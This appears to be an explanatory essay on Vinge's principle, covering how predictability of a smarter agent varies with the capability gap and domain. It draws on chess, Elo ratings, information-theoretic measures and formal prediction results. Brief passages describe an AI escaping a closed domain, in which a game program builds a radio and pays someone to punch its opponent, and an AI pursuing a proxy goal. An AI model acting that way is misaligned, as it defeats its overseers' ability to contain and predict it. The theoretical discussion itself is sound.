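# How the unpredictability of a smarter agent depends on the size and domain of the capability gap

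## The question and the concepts it needs

Vinge's principle is the claim that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about making advanced AI safe, reprints Vinge's account and adds the rule the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew from it, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, an author would already have to be that smart.

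Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to machines, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argued in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they cannot have known its moves in advance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the conditions that the domain must be too complicated for perfect play and that the predictor must work without machine aid. The second condition matters because, as a reader of the entry pointed out, a patient person could in theory work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right, though this would take an absurd amount of time. The principle applies to predictors with limited time and tools.

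If a weaker player could predict every move of a stronger one, they could copy those moves and would not be weaker. The weaker player must therefore miss some moves, but this does not establish how many. Someone who predicts nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves, and plays those predictions, will still depart from its choices about four times in a forty-move game. One bad move can be enough to lose, so that person would be a much weaker player than Deep Blue despite predicting its moves very well.

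### Two readings of the principle

On the all-or-nothing reading, any agent smarter than the predictor (a person, team or program) is opaque, regardless of how much smarter it is. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, comes closest to this view. He described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", and wrote that science-fiction authors already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge had in mind a world in which greater-than-human minds drive progress and build still greater ones, rather than one program slightly better than its makers at one task. His essay therefore supports the all-or-nothing reading for enormous gaps but barely addresses small ones.

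On the graded reading, predictability falls as the capability gap grows, at a rate that depends on the domain. The capability gap is how much better one agent is than another at a given kind of task, measured by results where possible. Yudkowsky's rule about fictional characters already suggests a matter of degree, since it contains the word "significantly". Arbital lists tricks by which an author can get a little past the rule, such as planting the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters, and reports the novelist Larry Niven's remark that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author who spends months on such a puzzle is a slow predictor keeping up with a fast agent. Vinge drew a similar line between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running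 at high speed might live through a thousand years without ever reaching a human insight. If he is right, extra time will close only some capability gaps.

If the all-or-nothing reading is correct, a predictor's success should drop sharply as soon as the other agent becomes more capable, and should stay about equally poor however large the gap grows. If the graded reading is correct, success should decline by steps, and a predictor who is helpless in one domain may do well in another. Writers on the subject have not always separated extremely powerful agents from agents of intermediate power, which are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. A reader of Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* complained that it moves between the two. The complaint seems fair, and it matters here because the two readings disagree about the intermediate agents.

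### Four things to predict

"Predicting an agent" can mean at least four things, and a single chess game can show how they differ. Suppose a good club player is in the middle of a game against a grandmaster and tries to predict what will happen.

The club player may try to predict the grandmaster's next move, out of perhaps thirty legal ones, or to list the moves the grandmaster might consider. Suppose the player lists five moves, and the grandmaster then gives up a rook for a bishop, which was not on the list. Omitting that move is a worse failure than ranking it fourth, because comparing the listed moves more carefully could not have corrected the forecast.

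The club player can also try to predict the grandmaster's whole plan, such as attacking a weak pawn on one side of the board, tying the defending pieces to it, and then breaking through on the other side. The club player might grasp this plan and still miss most of the moves, since several move orders serve it. The club player can also guess three natural-looking moves in a row and not see their purpose until it is too late. The last target of prediction is the outcome, and the club player knows before the game that the grandmaster will win.

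Arbital's entry *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, with a sufficiently intelligent agent, people become less confident of its exact actions and more confident of where those actions will lead. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and understood the criterion it used to choose them. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that nothing can be known about a smarter mind.

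In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) showed that a forecast of the outcome can improve while the forecast of the moves stays the same. He imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a chess player to tell the two apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man, the one that looked best to him. But he still expected Kasparov to win, because he believed Kasparov was the better player.

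In the same essay, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is sure that it will arrive. To be sure of this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets. The friend need not be any smarter than he is, because a gap in local knowledge is enough to make the turns unpredictable while the destination stays predictable. One reader compared the driver to a thermostat, which will bring the room to 20 degrees although nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather. Unpredictable steps towards a predictable end therefore do not prove superior intelligence, since the predictor may lack information about the circumstances. Measuring the effect of a capability gap requires holding that kind of ignorance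 fixed.

In chess, both players see the whole board, so they have the same information, and the pattern still holds. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. In any single position, the observer has the same expectations about RandomBlue's move as about Deep Blue's. Over a whole game, however, the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

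A surprising move should also change the observer's forecast of the result in opposite directions for the two opponents. If Deep Blue plays a move that the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the best one the observer could see, and the observer should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays that move, the random draw has probably produced a poor one, and the observer should expect to win sooner. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could never hold this pair of beliefs, because it would trace every line of play to the end and its forecast of the result would follow from its forecast of the moves. For a reasoner with limited computing power, knowing that an agent is good at reaching its goal adds information that a list of move probabilities leaves out.

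RandomBlue also makes it easier to think of prediction as a matter of degree. The observer could give each of twenty legal moves a probability of 5 per cent. Those probabilities would be calibrated, since moves rated at 5 per cent would turn up 5 per cent of the time, but RandomBlue would then pick its moves without regard to their quality. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, had described an earlier version of the machine, which ran on his own guesses about Kasparov's moves. A reader replied that this machine was one point on a continuum, in which better predictors produce stronger machines, and expected a very strong player if Kasparov himself supplied the probabilities. The reader offered no proof, but the idea fits well with treating prediction as a matter of degree. Many levels of predictive ability lie between blind guessing and perfect foresight, and Vinge's principle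 rules out only perfect foresight.

### Rich and closed domains

How far up that scale a predictor can get depends partly on the domain. In a closed domain, such as tic-tac-toe or chess confined to the board, everyone knows the rules and legal actions. A rich domain, such as Arbital's example of human psychology, has so many possible actions and undiscovered rules that no one can list the options or determine the most an agent could achieve.

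A closed domain can be easy or hard. Tic-tac-toe is so small that a person who knows the basic strategies can already play it perfectly. No player can be superhuman at it, so the expectation that a smarter agent will be unpredictable does not hold there. Chess is also closed, but it is vast. The club player could list every legal move in a position and still not know which are good.

Arbital also requires that, in a rich domain, more thinking keeps producing better results. Some problems have one excellent answer among countless useless ones and no sign of whether a guess was close, as with a combination lock that gives no feedback. A far more intelligent agent might do no better on such a problem than anyone else, so a large advantage in general ability can amount to almost no gap on a particular task.

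Domains that seem closed also tend to be connected to the outside world. Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe program can only draw, unless it can turn its circuits into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. In that case, the program was playing in the real world all along. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* responds to this worry with the working assumption that, apart from systems with extremely restricted options, any superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being beyond what people can hold in mind. Nobody measured that figure, and it applies only to superintelligence, which in Arbital's usage means an agent better than every human at every cognitive task. It does not cover an agent that is somewhat better at a few tasks.

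Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when a predictor cannot consider all of its possible strategies, and so cannot make sharp forecasts of what it can and cannot do. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts that the predictor lacks, and its strategy would not look workable even to a predictor who saw it beforehand. Of the four targets, cognitive uncontainability mainly concerns the set of actions.

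Yudkowsky illustrated it with a powerful chess program playing a human novice. On the board, the novice cannot contain the program, because it may make moves the novice would never imagine. In the wider world, the novice contains it easily, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the board. Only the domain differs between the two cases; the gap in chess skill is the same. This is awkward for an all-or-nothing reading that treats "smarter" as a single quantity, since the novice can predict the program in one domain while being unable to predict it in the other. A defender could correctly reply that the program is not smarter than the novice outside chess, but would then be conceding that capability gaps are specific to domains, which is half of the graded reading.

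An agent can be unpredictable without being more capable. Yudkowsky noted that a program may surprise people by searching among options they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall. He thought that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things could be viewed this way. A surprising action alone is therefore weak evidence of a capability gap.

### Measuring a gap: the Elo formula

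To ask how predictability changes with the gap, one needs a number for the gap. Chess has had a good one for decades. The Elo rating, which the Hungarian-American statistician Arpad Elo devised, expresses a player's strength as a single figure, and the difference d between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Under the formula, every 400 points of rating difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. A gap of 200 points therefore gives odds of about 3.16 to 1, the square root of ten, and an expected score of about 76 per cent. A gap of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1 and an expected score of about 91 per cent, and a gap of 800 points gives 100 to 1 and about 99 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a 200-point gap should give the same expected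 score between two beginners as between two masters.

Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) put an adult beginner at around 600 and the threshold for the grandmaster title at 2500. Only thirteen people have ever reached 2800. The best chess programs exceed 3600, about 800 points above the best humans. By the formula, a world champion should score around one point in a hundred games against them.

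Real results follow the curve fairly well. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, checked it against 1.54 million rated games and found that favourites scored slightly less than predicted at moderate gaps, with 88.2 per cent when they were exactly 400 points ahead. Favourites who were 700 to 900 points ahead typically scored between 98 and 100 per cent. The expected score differs from the chance of winning because draws are common. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that evenly matched strong players drew between 35 and 55 per cent of their games.

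Of the four targets, the formula covers only the outcome. Someone who has never learned how the pieces move can put two ratings into it and forecast the result about as well as a master could. That forecast depends on the gap between the two players, whereas a forecast of the moves depends on the gap between the predictor and the player making them. Separate measures of unpredictability are needed for moves, because a rating difference alone is not enough to determine how often a weaker predictor will guess them correctly.

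## Ways to measure how unpredictable an agent is to a given predictor

A grandmaster's next move may surprise a club player and look obvious to another grandmaster. Unpredictability therefore depends on both the agent and the predictor, and any measure of it has to specify both. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that whether something like a thermostat counts as an agent at all depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, such as where to draw the thermostat's boundary and what to accept as a real goal. The paper's case is philosophical, and it leaves a formal proof to later work. The narrower point about prediction is easier to establish, because anyone can score two observers on the same moves and compare the results.

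### Accuracy, cross-entropy and perplexity

The simplest score is first-guess accuracy, called move-matching accuracy in chess, which is the share of positions in which the predictor's first guess is the move played. It is easy to collect but ignores everything except the first guess, so a predictor who rated the played move a close second gets the same zero as one who thought it impossible.

Cross-entropy uses all of the predictor's probabilities. Before each move, the predictor gives every option x a probability q(x). After the move, the predictor pays a penalty of log2(1/q) bits for the option that occurred. An option rated at one half costs 1 bit, one rated at a quarter costs 2 bits, and one rated at a thousandth costs about 10. Cross-entropy is the average penalty, and lower is better. If the agent chooses each option with probability p(x), then

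cross-entropy = Σ p(x) · log2(1/q(x))

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy. It expresses the cross-entropy as the number of equally likely options the predictor is in effect choosing among. A predictor who assigns equal probability to each of 30 legal moves has a cross-entropy of about 4.9 bits and a perplexity of 30.

Suppose an expert, meeting the same kind of position many times, plays one of three moves, and a novice tries to forecast the choice.

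| Move | How often the expert plays it | Novice's probability | Penalty when it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.74 bits |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |
| All others | 0 | 0.15 | never occurs |

Averaging the penalties, weighted by how often the expert plays each move, gives a cross-entropy of about 1.85 bits, or a perplexity of 3.6. The novice's first guess is B, so first-guess accuracy is 20 per cent.

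A second novice might assign probabilities of 0.45 to A, 0.35 to B, 0.05 to C and 0.15 to other moves. This novice's first guess is right 70 per cent of the time, the highest rate anyone could reach against this expert. However, the novice's cross-entropy is about 1.54 bits, while a perfect forecast would score 1.16. Cross-entropy therefore reveals errors in the novice's probabilities that accuracy misses.

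### The agent's randomness and the predictor's shortfall

The figure of 1.16 bits is the entropy of the expert's choices. It is the average penalty for a predictor who knows the expert's habits exactly and sets q equal to p. Such a predictor still pays something because the expert does not always play the same move. Any further penalty comes from the predictor's own errors, and its size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

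KL divergence = Σ p(x) · log2(p(x)/q(x))

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

For the first novice, 1.85 = 1.16 + 0.69. Of the 0.69-bit shortfall, about 0.23 bits come from the probability the novice gives to moves the expert never plays, and the other 0.46 come from misjudging the relative probabilities of A, B and C.

Only the predictor's shortfall can reflect a capability gap, because entropy depends on the agent alone. If someone picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die, their choice has an entropy of about 1.58 bits, and a child who assigns each option a probability of one third predicts it as well as a genius could.

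Cross-entropy alone cannot distinguish a strong player from a random one. A calibrated observer would incur the same average penalty against Deep Blue as against RandomBlue, an imaginary opponent that draws its moves from the observer's own probabilities. Dividing the penalty into entropy and shortfall separates the two cases. Against RandomBlue, the observer's shortfall is zero by construction, so the whole penalty is entropy. If Deep Blue always plays the same move in the same position, its entropy is zero and the whole penalty is shortfall.

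A shortfall does not prove a capability gap. A grandmaster forecasting a beginner's moves will also have a shortfall, because beginners make mistakes that are hard to anticipate. The airport passenger who does not know the streets will have one too. A shortfall can count as evidence of a gap in ability only if the predictor has equal information and enough practice with the agent's habits.

Separating the two parts can also be hard. Most chess positions after the opening occur only once, so an observer sees a single move and not the probabilities of all the moves the agent might have made. However, no predictor's cross-entropy can fall below the agent's entropy. If the best available program scored 1.30 bits against the expert in the example, the expert's entropy would be at most 1.30 bits, and the novice's shortfall would be at least 0.55 bits. When two predictors forecast the same moves,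 the entropy cancels out of the difference between their scores, so comparing weak and strong predictors on one set of moves is safer than comparing one predictor's scores against different agents.

### Options the predictor never considered

Averages can hide rare and serious failures. If the novice had never thought of move C and so had given it no probability, a single appearance of C would have made the cross-entropy infinite. Forecasters avoid this by reserving some probability for "something else", which keeps the score finite but does not help anyone prepare for C.

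It therefore makes sense to record option coverage separately, as the share of the agent's actions that the predictor listed beforehand. A novice who listed only A and B would have 90 per cent coverage, and the remaining 10 per cent would measure cognitive uncontainability. In chess, the list needs a maximum length, say five moves, because a predictor could otherwise reach full coverage by listing every legal move.

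A measure should also record how much the predictor stands to lose when the agent acts outside the list. Suppose one chess player fails to list 10 per cent of an opponent's moves, and each omission lowers the player's expected score by 0.01 points. A second player fails to list only 1 per cent, but each omission lowers the expected score by 0.5 points. The second player is surprised a tenth as often but loses five times as much on average, 0.005 points per move against 0.001. For someone guarding against disaster, the second player is worse off despite having better accuracy and coverage.

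### Information that a limited predictor can use

In chess, the weaker player sees the whole board but cannot work out what it implies. Claude Shannon's classical information theory does not account for this difficulty because it assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but an analyst who cannot break it learns almost nothing from them.

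Their alternative starts with a predictive family, V, which is the set of forecasting methods a given kind of predictor is able to use. Each method f takes some evidence x, or no evidence at all (written ∅), and returns probabilities for the outcome y. The V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that methods in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of log2(1/f[x](y))

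The V-information that X holds about Y is the reduction in this penalty when the predictor gets to see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

In chess, X might be the position and Y the grandmaster's move. To use invented numbers, suppose the best forecast made without seeing the board has a loss of 8 bits. With the board in view, suppose the best method available to beginners has a loss of 4.5 bits and the best available to masters has a loss of 2.5. The position then holds 3.5 bits of usable information for beginners and 5.5 for masters. The formula thus expresses a difference in ability between two people looking at identical evidence.

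Xu and colleagues proved that enlarging the family never raises the V-entropy, so a predictor with more methods does at least as well. If the family includes every possible method, V-information becomes ordinary Shannon information. With limited families, computation can create usable information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. Decrypting a message adds no facts to the coded text, but it lets a reader predict much more. A grandmaster's written notes on a position could help a club player in the same way, even if they would tell a perfect reasoner nothing new.

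V-information is an average, and in individual cases evidence can make a prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for individual cases, which compares the predictor's penalty with and without the evidence. The result is negative when the predictor would have done better to ignore the evidence. This can happen when a novice notices an undefended piece and becomes sure that the grandmaster will take it, but the grandmaster plays another move.

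Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that V-entropy limits how much computation a forecasting method uses when it runs, but not how much it takes to find the method. The best method in the family might therefore be one that no real predictor would ever discover. They propose a single time limit on both finding and running the method, and choose the program that minimises the sum of its length in bits and its average penalty on the data. They call the program's length epiplexity, the structure that a limited observer can extract. The average penalty is time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

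A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret key into a much longer string of bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that almost every bit of that string is unpredictable to any observer restricted to efficient computation, even though the string's Shannon entropy is no greater than the length of the key. A simple program with a secret key can therefore be unpredictable to observers far more capable than itself. Nearly all of the observer's penalty is then shortfall, and none of it comes from the program being clever.

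Finzi and colleagues also showed that prediction can improve gradually with computing power and then jump. They trained neural networks to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change by a simple fixed rule, many steps ahead. Networks with little computing power did best by learning regularities in the patterns the rule produces, and they learned more of these as their computing power grew. Beyond a threshold, a network that worked through the rule step by step predicted better, and the total length of program and penalty fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon, because brute-force calculation is rarely feasible for natural data.

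### How far past behaviour constrains future behaviour

The measures so far work best when an observer can watch the agent repeatedly in similar circumstances. Forecasting what the agent will do in a new setting adds a difficulty that even a more intelligent observer would face. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer from behaviour alone. They assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and takes the best action according to that model. They also assume that the model is accurate about the effects of each action in the setting where the observer watched the agent. The observer sees the circumstances, actions and results, but not the model.

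Under one definition, an agent is weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. For example, suppose a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the original setting, treatment 0 helps 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 helps 60 per cent. Doctors then give the patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Under one causal model that fits all the observations, treatment 0 would now help 20 per cent of patients and treatment 1 would help 80 per cent. Under another model that fits them equally well, treatment 0 would help 80 per cent and treatment 1 would help 40 per cent. An observer who cannot tell which model the AI holds cannot rule out either treatment.

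The observations narrow the possible range for the AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 from [−1, 1] to [−0.4, 0.8]. The new range still includes both positive and negative values, so it doesn't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition for weak predictability when the new setting fixes some variables at known values. Roughly, an observer can exclude more when those values were already common in the old setting. Watching an agent that has mastered several settings tightens the limits further. But if the observer and the agent know only which variables will be affected, not how, the observer can never exclude any action, regardless of the past data. Facts about the new setting generally help, but not always enough. In the medical example, learning that 90 per cent of the new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40 per cent of the old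 ones, still left both treatments possible.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the range, which in the example runs from −0.4 to 0.8. If the AI's model is only approximately accurate, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI pursues a substitute goal that is met in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the intended goal is met, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the substitute relates to the intended goal, the range returns to −1 to 1. By contrast, knowing the agent's causal assumptions narrows the range.

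None of these results depends on the agent being smarter than the observer. They would hold even for an observer with unlimited computing power, because the observer lacks information about the agent's model. Some of people's shortfall in forecasting an AI in unfamiliar circumstances would therefore remain even if there were no capability gap. Competence helps the observer here, because an agent that reliably takes the best action lets the observer exclude inferior ones, whereas an agent that overlooks small differences in value might take either of two actions of similar value. But this only helps an observer who can work out which action is best, and a large capability gap would take that ability away.

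### From goals to full simulation

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much knowing an agent's goal helps to predict its behaviour. The method takes a proposed goal and, for each level of success at it, constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve that level. It then finds which of these behaviours best predicts the real agent, and subtracts the score for guessing uniformly from that behaviour's score. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Knowing that it wants cheese improves prediction by about 0.28 bits per choice. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the improvement is one bit, the most possible with two options.

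These scores assume that the person computing them knows which direction leads to the cheese. A club player knows that a grandmaster wants to win but cannot work out which moves win, so knowing the goal improves the club player's predictions much less. The scores also depend on the choice of goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the problem that observers may be unable to distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it, and argues that behavioural measures depend on assumptions built into their definitions of goals and agents.

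Some systems are easier to predict without mentioning goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is an agent pursuing a goal or a device that turns inputs into outputs. *Relative Abstracted Agency*, by Audere, replaces this two-way choice with an ordered list of five methods.

| Method | What the predictor relies on | Example |
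|---|---|---|
| Terminalizing | The agent's goals, with little attempt to foresee particular actions | An amateur forecasting the result of a game against the chess program Stockfish |
| Projecting | What the predictor would do with the agent's goals and resources | A competent player facing a level of Stockfish that they have a small chance of beating |
| Psychologizing | The same, adjusted for the agent's known strengths and weaknesses | Kasparov offering material to steer Deep Blue into a positional game |
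| Mechanizing | A model of the agent's particular processes, treated as machinery | People predicting the behaviour of jellyfish |
| Simulating | A highly accurate copy of the agent | Idealised reasoners with unlimited computing power |

Audere proposes that the best prediction method depends on the predictor's ability relative to the agent's. Reasoning from the agent's goals (terminalizing) usually works best when the agent is overwhelmingly superior, and mechanizing or simulating usually works best when the predictor is. In Audere's examples, projecting and psychologizing fall in between, where the predictor's own ideas about good actions are still a useful guide. A predictor who knows little about an agent's workings will also often have to reason from its goals. Audere offers no measurements, but if this ordering is right, a predictor facing an increasingly superior agent should lose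 the ability to predict individual moves first and the outcome last, because terminalizing aims to predict only the outcome.

The post also proposes a number for where a pair stands on the ladder. In its thought experiment, the predictor can get a truthful answer to one yes-or-no question about either the agent's physical state or its goals. SIM is the value of an answer about the physical state, and TERM is the value of an answer about the goals. The ratio TERM/SIM is the agent's relative abstracted agency. It should be above one for a person predicting a superintelligence and below one for a person predicting a rock, because facts about the rock's position are more useful than facts about what it "wants".

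Readers of the post asked how to separate the two kinds of question. An agent's goals are presumably stored in its physical state, so a well-chosen physical question could reveal a goal, and the ratio would then depend on which questions the rules allow. One reader also asked how to formalise predictions about agents with obvious limits, such as a cat that meows at a glass wall instead of walking around it to reach its food. Even if these problems were solved, the ratio would measure which kind of information is more useful, and a predictor could still do badly with both.

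Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, calls the top of the ladder Vingean agency and describes it in more detail. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He gains little by tracking her beliefs separately from his own, because he does not think she is mistaken about anything. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. At the other end is an Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely. In between, each knows some things that the other does not.

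Agency defined this way disappears if Bob becomes capable enough, even though Alice hasn't changed, which seems a serious objection to treating it as a fact about Alice. One reader replied that all useful abstractions behave like this. Someone who could track every molecule in and around a helium balloon could predict that it will rise without using the idea of density, but density is still a useful idea. Demski accepts that the notion depends on the observer, and thinks that theories of rational choice leave something out when they assume an observer who can already predict every decision. A measure of unpredictability should behave the same way, since the shortfall also reaches zero for a good enough predictor.

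Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) turns the idea into a formal test. Alice regards Bob as an agent pursuing a goal if, on learning his choice, she would make the same choice when pursuing that goal herself. She only has to think he is better informed or better at choosing than she is, not that he is infallible. One reader objected that a strong chess player would then fail to recognise a weaker one as an agent, and another pointed out that children are plainly agents although adults do nearly everything better. Demski answered that children often do surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals. When they do not, an observer can consider whether the child's choices would be worth copying for someone with less time, memory or data.

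Demski also hoped to rank agents by whose choice an observer would follow after hearing both, but a reader showed that such rankings can be inconsistent. For example, someone betting on a hidden coin might have three advisers. Carol is wrong once in a hundred times, Dave is wrong a quarter of the time, and Erin reveals only whether Carol has made a mistake. Anyone would follow Carol over Dave, and Dave over Erin, whose report alone carries no information about the coin. Yet someone who hears both Carol and Erin will do the opposite of what Carol advises when Erin reports a mistake. So even for guessing a coin, a single ranking of ability may not determine whose choices an observer should expect to be best.

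## What formal results say about small and large gaps

Mathematicians and philosophers have proved several results about when one agent can predict another. Each result uses a measurable proxy for capability, such as program length, memory size or the number of steps a player thinks ahead. With some proxies, predictability changes abruptly when the gap reaches a threshold. With others it changes gradually as the gap grows, and in a few cases the size of the gap makes no difference.

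### What Yampolskiy's proof excludes

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's principle into a short proof by contradiction. He defined unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
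2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

Like the argument about Deep Blue, the proof rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy writes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance and that his result only limits how accurate it can be, but the proof does not show what that limit is.

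The argument also does not depend on the size of the gap. It guarantees at least one error whether the agent is slightly or vastly smarter than the predictor, so it establishes only a very weak threshold. Yampolskiy separately suggests a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent, but he does not derive it.

Yampolskiy also cites two general limits on predicting programs. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given non-trivial way. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that we can learn what some programs will do only by running them. Both limits apply to programs that nobody would call intelligent, so we can't infer much about a capability gap from either. Yampolskiy reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found irreducible processes whose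 large-scale behaviour is predictable even though the small-scale details are not.

### How complex a predictor has to be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measured both the predictor and the sequence it predicts by program length. The sequence is an endless string of 0s and 1s generated by some program, and its Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The predictor is also a program, which reads the sequence so far and predicts the next bit. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

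Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a fixed constant. This bound is nearly the best possible, because a predictor of length n plus a small logarithmic term can learn all these sequences.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts, so the predictor is wrong at every step. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor because it adds just a few instructions to reverse the predictions. The resulting sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must be long enough that the sequence constructed against it has complexity greater than n.

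This threshold applies to predicting every sequence up to a given complexity, and it falls near the point where the two sides are equal. Individual sequences have no such threshold, and a simple predictor can learn one far more complex than itself if the sequence has the right kind of pattern. A program that always answers 0 can learn any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however complex its beginning. A slightly better program can learn any sequence that repeats one block forever, even if the block is a million random bits long.

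Legg also found that the sequences that need a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. After seeing n bits, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each, and uses one that matches the sequence so far to predict the next bit. After 100 bits, this would take around 10^60 steps. For agents that run on real machines, the obstacle is therefore computing time, not the length of the predictor. Length is also a poor proxy for intelligence, since including a million random digits makes a program complex but not intelligent.

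### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the evader wins if they differ. Suppose the evader chooses heads with probability p, independently in each round. No matcher can do better than always playing the likelier face, which wins a share of rounds equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. The matcher then wins 60 per cent of rounds if p is 0.6, and half if p is 0.5.

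Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the general rule that when someone chooses among n options with a good randomiser, any predictor's chance of success is 1/n. A child who plays matching pennies by tossing a fair coin is therefore as unpredictable as the strongest player in the world. Tossing the coin doesn't make the child any better at the game, though, since the child would win only half the rounds even against an opponent who always plays heads.

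### Automata with more and less memory

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993), Ben-Porath asked how much more memory a player needs to profit from an opponent's limited memory in repeated games such as matching pennies. He modeled each player as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, including a starting state. An action function assigns a move to each state, and a transition function determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's latest move. The automaton's size is its number of states. For example, a two-state automaton might play heads until its opponent plays tails, then play tails forever.

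The automata play a zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) infinitely many times, and each player's score is its average payoff per round. Before play starts, each player may pick an automaton at random from all those of the permitted size. The value of the one-shot game is the average payoff a player can guarantee by randomising well. In matching pennies, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0.

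Let the smaller automaton have n states and the larger one Q(n), with Q(n) ≥ n. Ben-Porath proved the following:

if ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n → ∞, then the value of the repeated game → the value of the one-shot game

The larger player's advantage disappears in the limit unless its size grows exponentially with n. Cubing the memory is not enough, because with Q(n) = n³ the ratio falls from about 0.14 when n is 100 to about 0.003 when n is 10,000.

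The smaller player protects itself by randomising. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (Neyman, 1997) gives a short proof in which the smaller player tosses a coin n times before the match and builds an automaton that plays the n results in a loop, ignoring its opponent. An opponent that could write down the loop would win every round from the second pass onwards, but the larger automaton's only memory is its states, and there are 2^n possible loops to tell apart.

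From any one state, the larger automaton's chance of winning noticeably more than half of the next n rounds against a random loop is at most e^(−Cn), where C depends on what counts as noticeable. The automaton might begin a pass through the loop in any of its Q(n) states, so the chance that at least one starting state leads to such a result is at most Q(n) · e^(−Cn). This bound goes to zero as n grows if ln Q(n)/n goes to zero.

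This protection exists only because the larger player does not know which automaton it faces. If it knew the smaller automaton's design and starting state, it could track that automaton's state and win every round. This would take only n states, so the larger player would not need a size advantage.

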